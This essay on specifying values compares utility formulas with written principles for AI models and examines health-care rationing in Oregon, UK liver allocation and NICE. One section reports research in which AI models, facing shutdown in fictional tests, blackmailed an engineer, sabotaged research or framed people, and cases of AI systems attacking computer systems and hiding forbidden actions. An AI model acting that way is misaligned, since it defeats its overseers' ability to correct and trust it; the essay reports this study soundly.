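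Some of these results are unsurprising. All four starting papers concern training on human preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences and to maximize a reward fitted to them. A sample that began with work on ethics or law would look different. The annotators gave the same answer about 84% of the time on utility maximization and 86% on preferences versus principles, but only about half the time on whether values were thin or thick, or static or dynamic. The 3% for thick descriptions is therefore a rough figure. The finding that most of these papers never explain what they mean by values is more reliable, with 75% agreement, and depends less directly on the sampling.

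A paper can be useful without defining values. For example, an engineer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without a theory of what is good. The omission becomes a serious problem when the paper claims that the resulting model is aligned with human values in general.

### Written principles that a model interprets

In practice, the main alternative to a utility function is a document of written principles. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude language models should act and why, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Neither assigns a number to every outcome. The developer trains the model on the principles, and the model interprets them in each conversation.

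*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to think utility is the wrong thing to specify. A person who buys a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability, bulk and effect on the environment, and can keep adding to the list. Nobody can score an option precisely on 24 such criteria or say whether safety matters three times as much as beauty or one and a half times. Most values are also implicit, so people rely on them without noticing. Heylighen thinks language models pick up many of these values from human writing, and that the real task is to make the models apply them well.

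He also concludes that a complete utility function is impossible because no computer could evaluate every combination of circumstances. This goes too far, because expected life-years can score any outcome a dispatcher describes without anyone having to list every outcome in advance. The score leaves out a great deal because the formula is flawed, not because computing power is limited.

Experiments can test whether a model that has read its principles will act on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure of earlier Claude models. In one fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail. Other tests gave it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

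Training the model on thousands of similar situations in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then produced new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethical obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the difference came largely from the reasoning.

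A very different set of conversations, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice in line with the constitution, produced the same improvement. This set was about a twenty-eighth of the size. Its effect also carried over better, as the model trained on it did best in a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was essential. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate went back up to 19%.

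Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which were about blackmail. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error. But the models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, which suggests they had not fully adopted the character described in the documents.

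These results support the claim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that reasons carry over to new cases better than bare choices do. However, they concern a fairly easy moral question, since hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer. The tests measure whether the model keeps to a principle when it has an incentive to break it, not whether it weighs two good principles well. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Even with a constitution, trial-and-error training still raises a reward score, and the developer has to make sure that the score agrees with the constitution.

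Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account of such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's reasons for the team's new priorities include cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases close to a test improved the test score and little else. Together they suggest that written principles can carry over to new situations when the training explains them well and in varied settings, but that a developer cannot assume they have.

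### Where the trade-offs go

Suppose an ambulance service replaces the formula in its dispatch program with a page of instructions to do the most good, keep its promises and leave nobody waiting unreasonably long. The instructions contain no weights, but the program still has to choose between patients. After a year of calls, an auditor might find that the program is equally likely to choose either patient when one would gain three more years of life than the other, who has waited 30 minutes longer. The program is then treating a minute of waiting as worth about a tenth of a year of life, although nobody wrote or approved that number.

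If the program's choices satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, some utility function describes them exactly. If they violate the axioms, the program may trade minutes for years at different rates on different days. Either way, patients gain and lose as they would under an explicit formula. The designers of the Human Development Index published their method, so Ravallion could work out what it implied. With a language model, people can read the principles but not how much weight the model gives each one. Its written reasoning may help, but Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. An explanation may therefore leave out how the model reached its answer.

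Some trade-offs do disappear. A rule against torture excludes the sadist's pleasure instead of giving it a low weight, and a right to choose one's own books means that nobody has to measure how much Prude minds. But respecting that right means giving up the outcome that both men would have preferred. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of schooling also avoids trade-offs as long as there is enough money. When there isn't, someone has to decide who falls below the minimum, which is a trade-off again.

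People can also challenge reasons in a way that they can't challenge weights. If a dispatcher explains that B came first because someone had promised B help, A's family can dispute whether there was a promise and whether it should have mattered. They can't do this with a score of 5.3 against 5.1. But the family can challenge only the reasons they are given, and a consistent bias may never appear among them. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate between Japanese and American lives, which nobody at OpenAI had written down.

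## What happened when health systems ranked patients and treatments by formula

In May 1990 the US state of Oregon released a ranking of about 1,600 medical treatments, calculated with a single formula. The trade-offs were all written down, so anyone could work out why one treatment ranked above another. The commission responsible soon abandoned the ranking because the results looked absurd. Critics still disagree about whether the formula, the data or people's reactions were to blame.

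### Oregon's formula

Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped using it to pay for organ transplants, so that the money could go to prenatal care and basic care for children. Later that year a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a bone marrow transplant. *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes how the case pushed the state to set its priorities in public. Under a 1989 law, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line. A commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how far down the list it could afford to pay.

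Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reprints an evaluation of the method from 1992 by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress. The commission paired each condition with a treatment and gave the pair a score:

score = C / (NB × D),

where C is the cost in dollars, NB is the net benefit and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. Net benefit is the average improvement in a patient's health, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. Multiplying it by D gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life multiplied by a health score. The formula therefore calculates the cost of one QALY, and the treatments with the lowest scores came first.

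Panels of clinicians estimated patients' chances of being dead, ill or in perfect health after five years, with and without treatment. To put a value on each kind of illness, interviewers telephoned 1,001 residents and asked them to rate 29 limitations and symptoms from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. The OTA's appendix, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, reports that the survey took about 4,500 calls and that each interview lasted 30 to 40 minutes.

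The OTA works through the example of surgery for children with chronic ear infections:

| State after five years | Value | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble thinking clearly, limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |

The average value is 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, so the net benefit is 0.241. The surgery cost $1,500 and the benefit was supposed to last 69 years, which gives a score of about $90 per QALY.

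More than half of this benefit comes from the clinicians' estimate that 15% of untreated children would die within five years, which seems very high for an ear infection. If they had estimated that 1% would die and the other 14% would be in perfect health, the surgery would have cost about $215 per QALY. A single doubtful estimate could therefore move a treatment a long way down the list.

### Tooth caps and appendectomies

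DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked for the state on the programme, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) that Oregon's ranking conflicted with the judgement of every commission member. They recall that cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive treatments for very serious conditions.

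The best-known comparison is between capping a tooth and removing an inflamed appendix. David Hadorn published the figures in 1991 in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*:

| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Appendectomy | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.56 | $123 |

The commission's own scores differ slightly because it did not round the inputs, but they also put tooth caps a few places higher.

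One appendectomy produces about 145 times as many QALYs as one tooth cap. But it costs as much as 150 tooth caps, which together produce 48 QALYs, slightly more than the appendectomy. The formula can therefore rank tooth caps higher without valuing a tooth as highly as a life. Someone who still prefers the appendectomy can object that many small benefits don't add up to one life, or that the numbers are wrong.

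The numbers look doubtful. A net benefit of 0.08 implies that living with the damaged tooth is 8% as bad as being dead, and $38 was a low price for capping a tooth even in 1990. If the net benefit were 0.01, a tooth cap would cost more than $950 per QALY and rank far below the appendectomy.

### Seventeen categories and moves by hand

The commission gave up the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked after public hearings and 47 community meetings. The top category was treatment for acute conditions that would otherwise be fatal and from which patients could recover fully. It now included appendectomies. Maternity care was second, and treatments that make little or no difference were last. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments by net benefit, leaving out cost. Its members then went through the list line by line and moved whatever seemed out of place.

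The OTA found that only 47% of treatments stayed within 25 lines of their calculated position, while 24% moved at least 100 lines. The final list, issued in May 1991, had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587. A treatment's final position had a correlation of 0.85 with its category but 0.47 with net benefit alone, so the calculation now mattered much less than the commission's judgement.

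The categories also produced odd results. A one-off treatment for a chronic condition ranked in a higher category than a repeated one, even if patients ended up equally healthy. The commission favored one-off treatments because they are usually cheaper and more convenient, but the categories did not reflect how much cheaper they were.

### The federal rejection

Oregon needed federal permission to limit Medicaid in this way. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it because the plan appeared to violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. His department objected that the ranking assumed a disabled person's life was worth less than anyone else's.

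The original formula gave less value to saving the life of someone who would be disabled afterward. Survey respondents judged that needing a walker or wheelchair takes away 0.373 of the value of perfect health. Saving the life of someone who will then need a wheelchair therefore scores at most 0.627 a year, while saving someone who will be perfectly healthy scores 1. The categories had a similar effect because they ranked life-saving treatment with full recovery above life-saving treatment without full recovery.

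The federal lawyers also argued that people without a disability underestimate the quality of life with one. In Oregon's survey, people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than others did in 12 cases, including the use of a walker or wheelchair. The state replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the list. But its own analysis showed that replacing all the survey values with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places.

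Oregon removed the survey data, and the revised list took effect in February 1994, according to the state's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*. DiPrete and Coffman write that federal officials would accept only two objective factors, the cost of a treatment and whether it prevents death. The commissioners therefore relied more on their own judgement, which brought back many of the public's values informally. The change met the legal objection to the survey but made the remaining value judgements harder to check.

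### A second formula

Oregon returned to a formula in 2006. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) gives it as

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need.

Total impact adds up ratings of how much the condition affects healthy life, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups. For some categories it also includes how well early treatment prevents complications. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 5, and need is the share of cases that require medical care. Cost affects the ranking only when scores are tied. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

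The category weights corrected an error in how the ranking combined category and usefulness. Under a strict order of categories, even the least useful service in the first category ranks above the most useful one in the second. With weights, a very useful service can rank above a less useful one from a higher category.

Commissioners moved fewer than 5% of lines by hand under this formula, compared with more than 70% under the previous method. That is a large improvement, but the commission had chosen the criteria and weights, so the formula partly reflected its members' own opinions. DiPrete and Coffman add that the set of treatments Oregon would not pay for stayed almost the same.

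Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) explains that the federal government requires the state, by January 1, 2027, to stop using the list to decide what Medicaid covers. In 2026 Oregon funded 470 of the list's 641 lines. Some treatments ranked below the funded lines met the state's definition of medical necessity, but Oregon refused to pay for them because of the budget. After the change it will cover these treatments if they fall within the services its Medicaid plan promises, and it will keep a revised list as guidance on which treatments are necessary. The state expects the additional coverage to raise its payments to the organisations that manage patients' care by about 0.7%.

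### The urge to rescue or poor data

Hadorn blamed the first list's failure on the *rule of rescue*, people's strong urge to save someone in immediate danger of death even when the money could do more good elsewhere. In his view, better data would not have fixed the list, because the cost-effectiveness formula counts the size of a benefit but not whether the patient is about to die.

The physician and health economist David Eddy replied the same year in *Oregon's Methods: Did Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Fail?*, arguing that the commission had never tested the method fairly because its data were poor and it had defined many treatments too broadly. Budetti (1991) made similar complaints in *Medicaid Rationing in Oregon*, pointing out that the state used the prices billed to Medicaid as though they were costs, and that little research existed on how well most treatments worked.

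The OTA's checks support Eddy on data quality. Its reviewers examined 35 lines of the 1991 list and found the net benefit hard to justify in 22 of them. Ten lines covered conditions so different that no single estimate could be reliable. One line elsewhere on the list included both a simple sore throat and gangrene of the tonsils.

The survey was no better. Of the 1,001 respondents, 381 gave inconsistent answers, such as rating the need for a wheelchair as worse than the need for both a wheelchair and help to eat or use the toilet. On average, respondents rated stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea about as bad as severe burns over large areas of the body. They also rated being overweight or having acne as worse than losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma.

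Better data might still have produced an unacceptable list. Where the OTA's reviewers could tell the direction of an error, they found as many overestimates of benefit as underestimates. Such errors scramble a ranking, but they don't obviously explain why minor treatments ranked so high. The survey answers suggest a tendency to exaggerate minor problems, which would explain it better. Inconsistent answers alone had a smaller effect. The OTA estimated that correcting them would have moved only 49 of the 709 lines by ten places or more, if the commission had ordered each category strictly by net benefit.

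The commission's later decisions also show limits to the urge to rescue. Its members wanted to save lives, but they considered costs and the chance of success too. After the treatments had been ranked by categories that put life-saving treatment first and left out cost, the commissioners moved 15 of the 25 most expensive treatments down by at least 100 lines. They also moved treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and liver transplants for liver cancer below the funding cutoff. In 2006 the commission gave prevention a weight of 95 and the treatment of fatal conditions a weight of 40, although similar treatments had headed the 1991 list.

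A better test would begin with accurate costs, narrowly defined treatments and carefully checked health ratings. People would then see the corrected ranking and the number of patients that the same money could treat. If they accepted the ranking, Eddy would be right. If they still moved life-saving treatments up, researchers would have to find out whether danger of death was the reason. They could ask people to choose between two treatments that cost the same and each give one person 40 QALYs. One would save someone from dying, and the other would cure a severe disability in someone whose life was not in danger. Preferring the first would be evidence for the rule of rescue, because a dislike of adding up many small benefits could not explain that choice.

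Nobody in Oregon tested whether people would accept a ranking built from their own ratings. In experiments reported in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001), people wanted to move costly treatments up even in rankings built this way, which suggests that better data alone might not be enough to make a ranking acceptable.

### Five years of survival after a liver transplant

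Oregon ranked treatments, whereas the United Kingdom uses software to rank individual patients. Its organ donation service, NHS Blood and Transplant, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in 2018. When a liver becomes available from a donor whose brain has died, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the waiting list, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The service usually offers the liver first to the patient with the highest score.

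The score is the time a patient can expect to live during the next five years with the transplant, minus the time they can expect to live during those years without it. Nothing after the fifth year counts. Suppose two patients have equally severe liver disease:

| Patient's age | Expected survival within five years, without transplant | With transplant | Score | Years gained over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
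| 30 | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 1.1 years | 30 |
| 62 | 2.5 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 years | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver. The 30-year-old is less likely to die soon without a transplant, because a younger body copes better with the disease. With a transplant, both patients would probably survive most of the five years that the formula counts. The younger patient's main advantage is the decades that could follow, which the score leaves out. This is a combination error, because the formula includes survival but caps it at five years.

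In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia and colleagues used records from Edinburgh's transplant unit and simulated data to model how the prioritisation score ranked patients aged 25 to 49 against patients aged 60 or over. The score tended to favour the older group over younger people with similarly severe disease.

In an earlier letter, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia and colleagues reported a different fault. For some patients, the program predicted longer survival without a transplant if they had liver cancer than if they did not. Better data or a better statistical model could correct this prediction error without changing the objective. But the five-year limit would disadvantage younger patients even if every prediction were perfect.

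The health service justifies the score by saying that it saves lives. Allen and colleagues, who include statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. They also found that patients survived longer after joining the list. Before 2018, livers went to regional transplant centres, which chose among their own patients, so a person's chances depended partly on where they lived.

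These results are a good reason not to return to the old system, but they don't justify the five-year limit, because a score can reduce deaths overall and still give too little weight to what younger patients stand to lose. A practical reason for the limit is that longer-term predictions are less reliable. At the end of 2024 the score still counted only five years, despite calls from doctors and patients to change it.

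A longer limit would favor younger patients over older ones. If the score counted whole lifetimes, the 30-year-old in the example would come first by 30 years to 12, and people over 60 might rarely reach the top of the list. Many people think both that a young adult has more to lose and that a hospital should not turn someone away for being old. The choice between five years, ten years and a lifetime therefore depends on ethics as well as statistics.

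### Extra weight for severe illness

England's health service still uses QALYs, but it no longer counts them all equally. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the service should fund, mainly by comparing their cost per QALY with a limit. For many years the usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000, and in December 2025 the government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. Since 2022 NICE has given extra weight to QALYs for people with severe illnesses.

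It measures severity by how much health patients lose under existing treatment. The *absolute shortfall* is the number of QALYs they lose compared with healthy people of the same age and sex. The *proportional shortfall* is that loss as a fraction of what the healthy people can expect. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight:

| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight for each QALY |
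|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 | Less than 0.85 | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 1.2 |
| At least 18 | At least 0.95 | 1.7 |

Suppose a disease reduces a 30-year-old's expected QALYs from 40 to 15. The absolute shortfall is 25, so the weight is 1.7. A 75-year-old whose expected QALYs fall from 8 to 1 has an absolute shortfall of 7 but a proportional shortfall of 0.875, so the weight is 1.2. With the absolute measure alone, very few old people could qualify for extra weight. A drug that costs £45,000 per ordinary QALY costs about £26,500 per weighted QALY for the younger patient and £37,500 for the older one.

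This repairs an omission, because an unweighted QALY ignores how badly off the patient is to begin with. But it also creates a risk of combination errors. A patient with an absolute shortfall of 17.9 gets a weight of 1.2, and one with a shortfall of 18 gets 1.7, although their situations are almost identical. NICE also chose the weights so that the new rule would cost about as much as an earlier one that favoured end-of-life treatments. Matching that cost gives no reason to think that 1.7 reflects how much the public cares about severity.

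Another approach addresses the objection that defeated Oregon's plan in 1992. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American nonprofit that assesses drug prices, reports *equal value* life years, which give every year of added life the same health score. Extending a wheelchair user's life by 20 years therefore counts as much as extending anyone else's by 20 years. However, this measure cannot distinguish a drug that gives a patient 20 healthy years from one that gives the same patient 20 years of severe pain. For this reason, the institute also reports ordinary QALYs, and whoever uses the figures must decide how much weight to give each measure.

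NICE's weights would also have reversed Oregon's most famous comparison. Someone who would die of appendicitis in their twenties has a very large shortfall, so each QALY from an appendectomy would count 1.7 times. The appendectomy's cost would fall from $123 to about $73 per weighted QALY, well below the $119 for a tooth cap. But if the price of a tooth cap fell to $20, its cost per QALY would be about $63, and the tooth cap would rank first again.

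Someone who thinks that no number of tooth caps can outweigh a life will reject any formula that gives a life a finite weight. They could accept a layered utility that puts saving lives first, but the health service would then have to stop capping teeth until it had paid for every treatment with any chance of preventing a death. Anyone who also rejects that policy holds conflicting judgements.

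## Whether people's judgements are consistent enough to serve as a standard

More than a third of the people in Oregon's telephone survey contradicted themselves when they rated illnesses. If most judgements are this inconsistent, a formula that conflicts with them may not be wrong. A programmer can use a judgement as a standard only if people would make the same judgement a month later, when the question is worded differently, and after seeing what else it commits them to. Psychologists and economists have tested all three conditions and found some judgements much more consistent than others.

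### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way expected utility forbids. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. They choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
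| C | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people choose A because it is certain. They also choose D because a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one million.

No utility function fits both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

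and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5). Preferring D to C means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), the exact opposite. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The other 89 tickets pay the same whichever option a person picks from the pair, so the independence axiom does not let them affect the choice.

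Allais tried the choices on the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory contained a version of this axiom, and Savage chose A and D. After thinking it over, Savage switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais did not think the original choices were an error. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais was arguing about what a rational person may prefer, not only about how real people behave.

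One defence of choosing A and D is that the utilities leave out regret. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be much worse than getting nothing when the chances were always poor. Suppose u(0) is 0, u(1) is 1 and u(5) is 1.2, but getting nothing after refusing a certain million has a utility of −2. Then A scores 1 and B scores 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, while C scores 0.11 and D scores 0.12. A and D both win, so the choices are consistent and the original formula was incomplete. But adding a new outcome for every awkward choice can make any set of choices consistent, so someone still has to decide whether regret is worth counting.

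### Changing the words or the number

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the second. The programmes are the same in both versions, so no function of the number of deaths can account for both majorities' choices.

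Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same shift, at about half its original size. Also in 2014, David Mandel argued that people may not be inconsistent, because many of them read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400". The sure programme is then better under the first wording than under the second. In his experiments the effect vanished when the text said "exactly", but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found that it survived exact wording. This reading may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

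People can give too little weight to numbers, as well as too much to wording. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Dividing each average by the number of birds gives a value of 4 cents per bird for the first group and about a twentieth of a cent for the last.

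*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) cites the bird survey as a case of scope insensitivity, the tendency to neglect the size of a problem. It adds that people show this tendency at least when each person sees only one of the numbers. Critics pointed out that the survey also described the birds as a tiny share of the population, about 2% at most, so the three losses may have seemed equally minor. Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that people usually offered more money for larger benefits. The bird survey is therefore good evidence that we can't work out a price per bird from a single answer of this kind, but weaker evidence that people don't care about numbers.

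### How people judge populations

The theorems about populations rest on conditions that philosophers find hard to deny. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola and colleagues asked what other people think. They used a welfare scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss) and told participants to assume there was plenty of room and resources.

People cared about both total and average happiness. When everyone was equally happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, so they weren't judging by the average alone. They also preferred 4,000 people at +60 to 6,000 at +40, although the total was the same. Neither measure explains why they slightly preferred a happy civilization of one billion to one of ten billion. Some wrote that they were worried about crowding, despite the instructions.

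In another experiment, total and average pointed in opposite directions. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with a larger and less happy civilization, on a scale from 1 (the small one is definitely better) to 7 (the large one is). The researchers told half of them to answer from the gut and half to think long and hard:

| Larger civilization | Gut answer | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
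| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Reflection moved the answers towards the larger total. At +70 it moved the average answer across the midpoint, so a programmer who wants to match people's intuitions has to choose between the answers people give with reflection and those they give without it.

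Participants' judgements about unhappy populations conflicted. They compared a civilization of 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 with one that had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they thought the second was better, although it only added 1,000 people in terrible suffering. But when asked in general terms, they said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the average. About 35% of participants gave conflicting answers to the general question and the particular cases, compared with 27% for happy populations.

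These results only partly support the conditions in Arrhenius's theorem. Participants preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50, so most people would probably accept Quality, the condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. However, no experiment used lives barely worth living. The evidence is mixed on Dominance Addition, which allows adding lives worth living if everyone already there also benefits. In the closest test, where nobody already there benefited, participants thought that adding 1,000 people at +10 to 1,000 people at +100 made things worse. But when asked in general terms, they thought it good to add happy people who would lower the average. Philosophers can therefore cite these results either for or against Dominance Addition. Caviola and colleagues did not test the other two conditions, Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance.

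The weight people give to suffering depends on the question, so no single survey answer can be taken as that weight. Participants rated adding one extremely happy person about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad, which suggests equal weights. But when asked what mixture would make a whole world better than nothing, they wanted about 62% of its people to be happy if happiness and suffering were equally intense, or 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. When the examples were falling in love and being tortured, they wanted about three happy people for each unhappy one. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites another survey, in which people would push a button to create a new world only if it had about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Some of this variation is reasonable, since torture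 may be more intense than love, and creating a world is a more serious matter than judging one.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) objects that the experiments leave out much of what makes a human life go well. If participants were thinking of those other things, some of their apparent inconsistencies may come from omissions in the welfare scale.

### Showing people their own contradictions

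Savage changed his mind once he saw what his choices implied. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They described six axioms to 110 people, mostly students, using coloured circles to represent lotteries. For each axiom, participants could let it make a choice for them or choose for themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% let any given axiom choose. Only about 10% did so for rules that prescribed the opposite, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, so participants were not just agreeing to everything.

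They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed participants each axiom they had endorsed beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the axiom or leave the conflict alone. The researchers later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, about independence only:

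| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(The few remaining participants changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

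When people resolved a conflict, they sided with the axiom nearly four times out of five. This supports Savage, and also Harsanyi's hope that general principles can correct particular judgements. But the case for the independence axiom is much weaker. People left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as to fit its opposite, so some may simply have followed whatever rule they were shown. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, whereas those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

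Participants may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. They did so more often at their last opportunity than at their first, though in the main experiment the difference could be due to chance. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the rule that removing an option someone did not choose should not change their choice. They found no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

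Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design favoured the axioms. Absurd opposites make any axiom look sensible, and the lotteries gave no hint of why someone might want to break one. Their own experiment left out the opposites, let all 237 participants revise everything, and showed what each lottery would pay for every number from 1 to 100:

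| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better by any rule based only on prizes and probabilities. But someone who chooses the first and draws the number 90 gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42% of people chose the second lottery.

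Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept the choice after seeing that it conflicted with the axiom and also declined to let the axiom determine the choice. They counted it as a mistake if the person changed the choice and accepted the axiom. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They tested only the part of independence that the Allais choices violate, and there too intentional violations outnumbered mistakes. The same was true of transitivity, although most participants never violated it.

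The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Other research is also divided. Herweg and colleagues report that people who simply revisit their choices tend to become more consistent with expected utility, but people who hear an argument against their choices often keep them. A programmer therefore can't assume that people would accept every axiom if they thought harder, because some have thought about it and prefer to avoid regret.

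### What averaging can and cannot remove

Inconsistent survey answers can come from noise, disagreement between people, or a contradiction within each person's judgements, and collecting more data removes only the noise.

Suppose 1,000 people all prefer treatment X to treatment Y, but each gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. About 850 will choose X, so the majority answer will still be correct. Much real inconsistency is like this. In the life-story experiment, people often reversed their own choices, but the researchers could still estimate what most of them preferred.

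Kaj Sotala's forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes one way such noise could arise. Suppose option A gains 200 in one situation and loses 200 in another, while option B loses 500 in the first situation and gains 500 in the second. Someone who gives 60% of their attention to the first situation values A at 40 and B at −100, so they choose A. If they give the first situation only 40%, A is worth −40 and B is worth 100, so they choose B. Their values haven't changed, and averaging over many occasions would recover them. But Sotala adds that people's values also change, and the average of someone's answers at 20 and at 60 may not describe them at either age.

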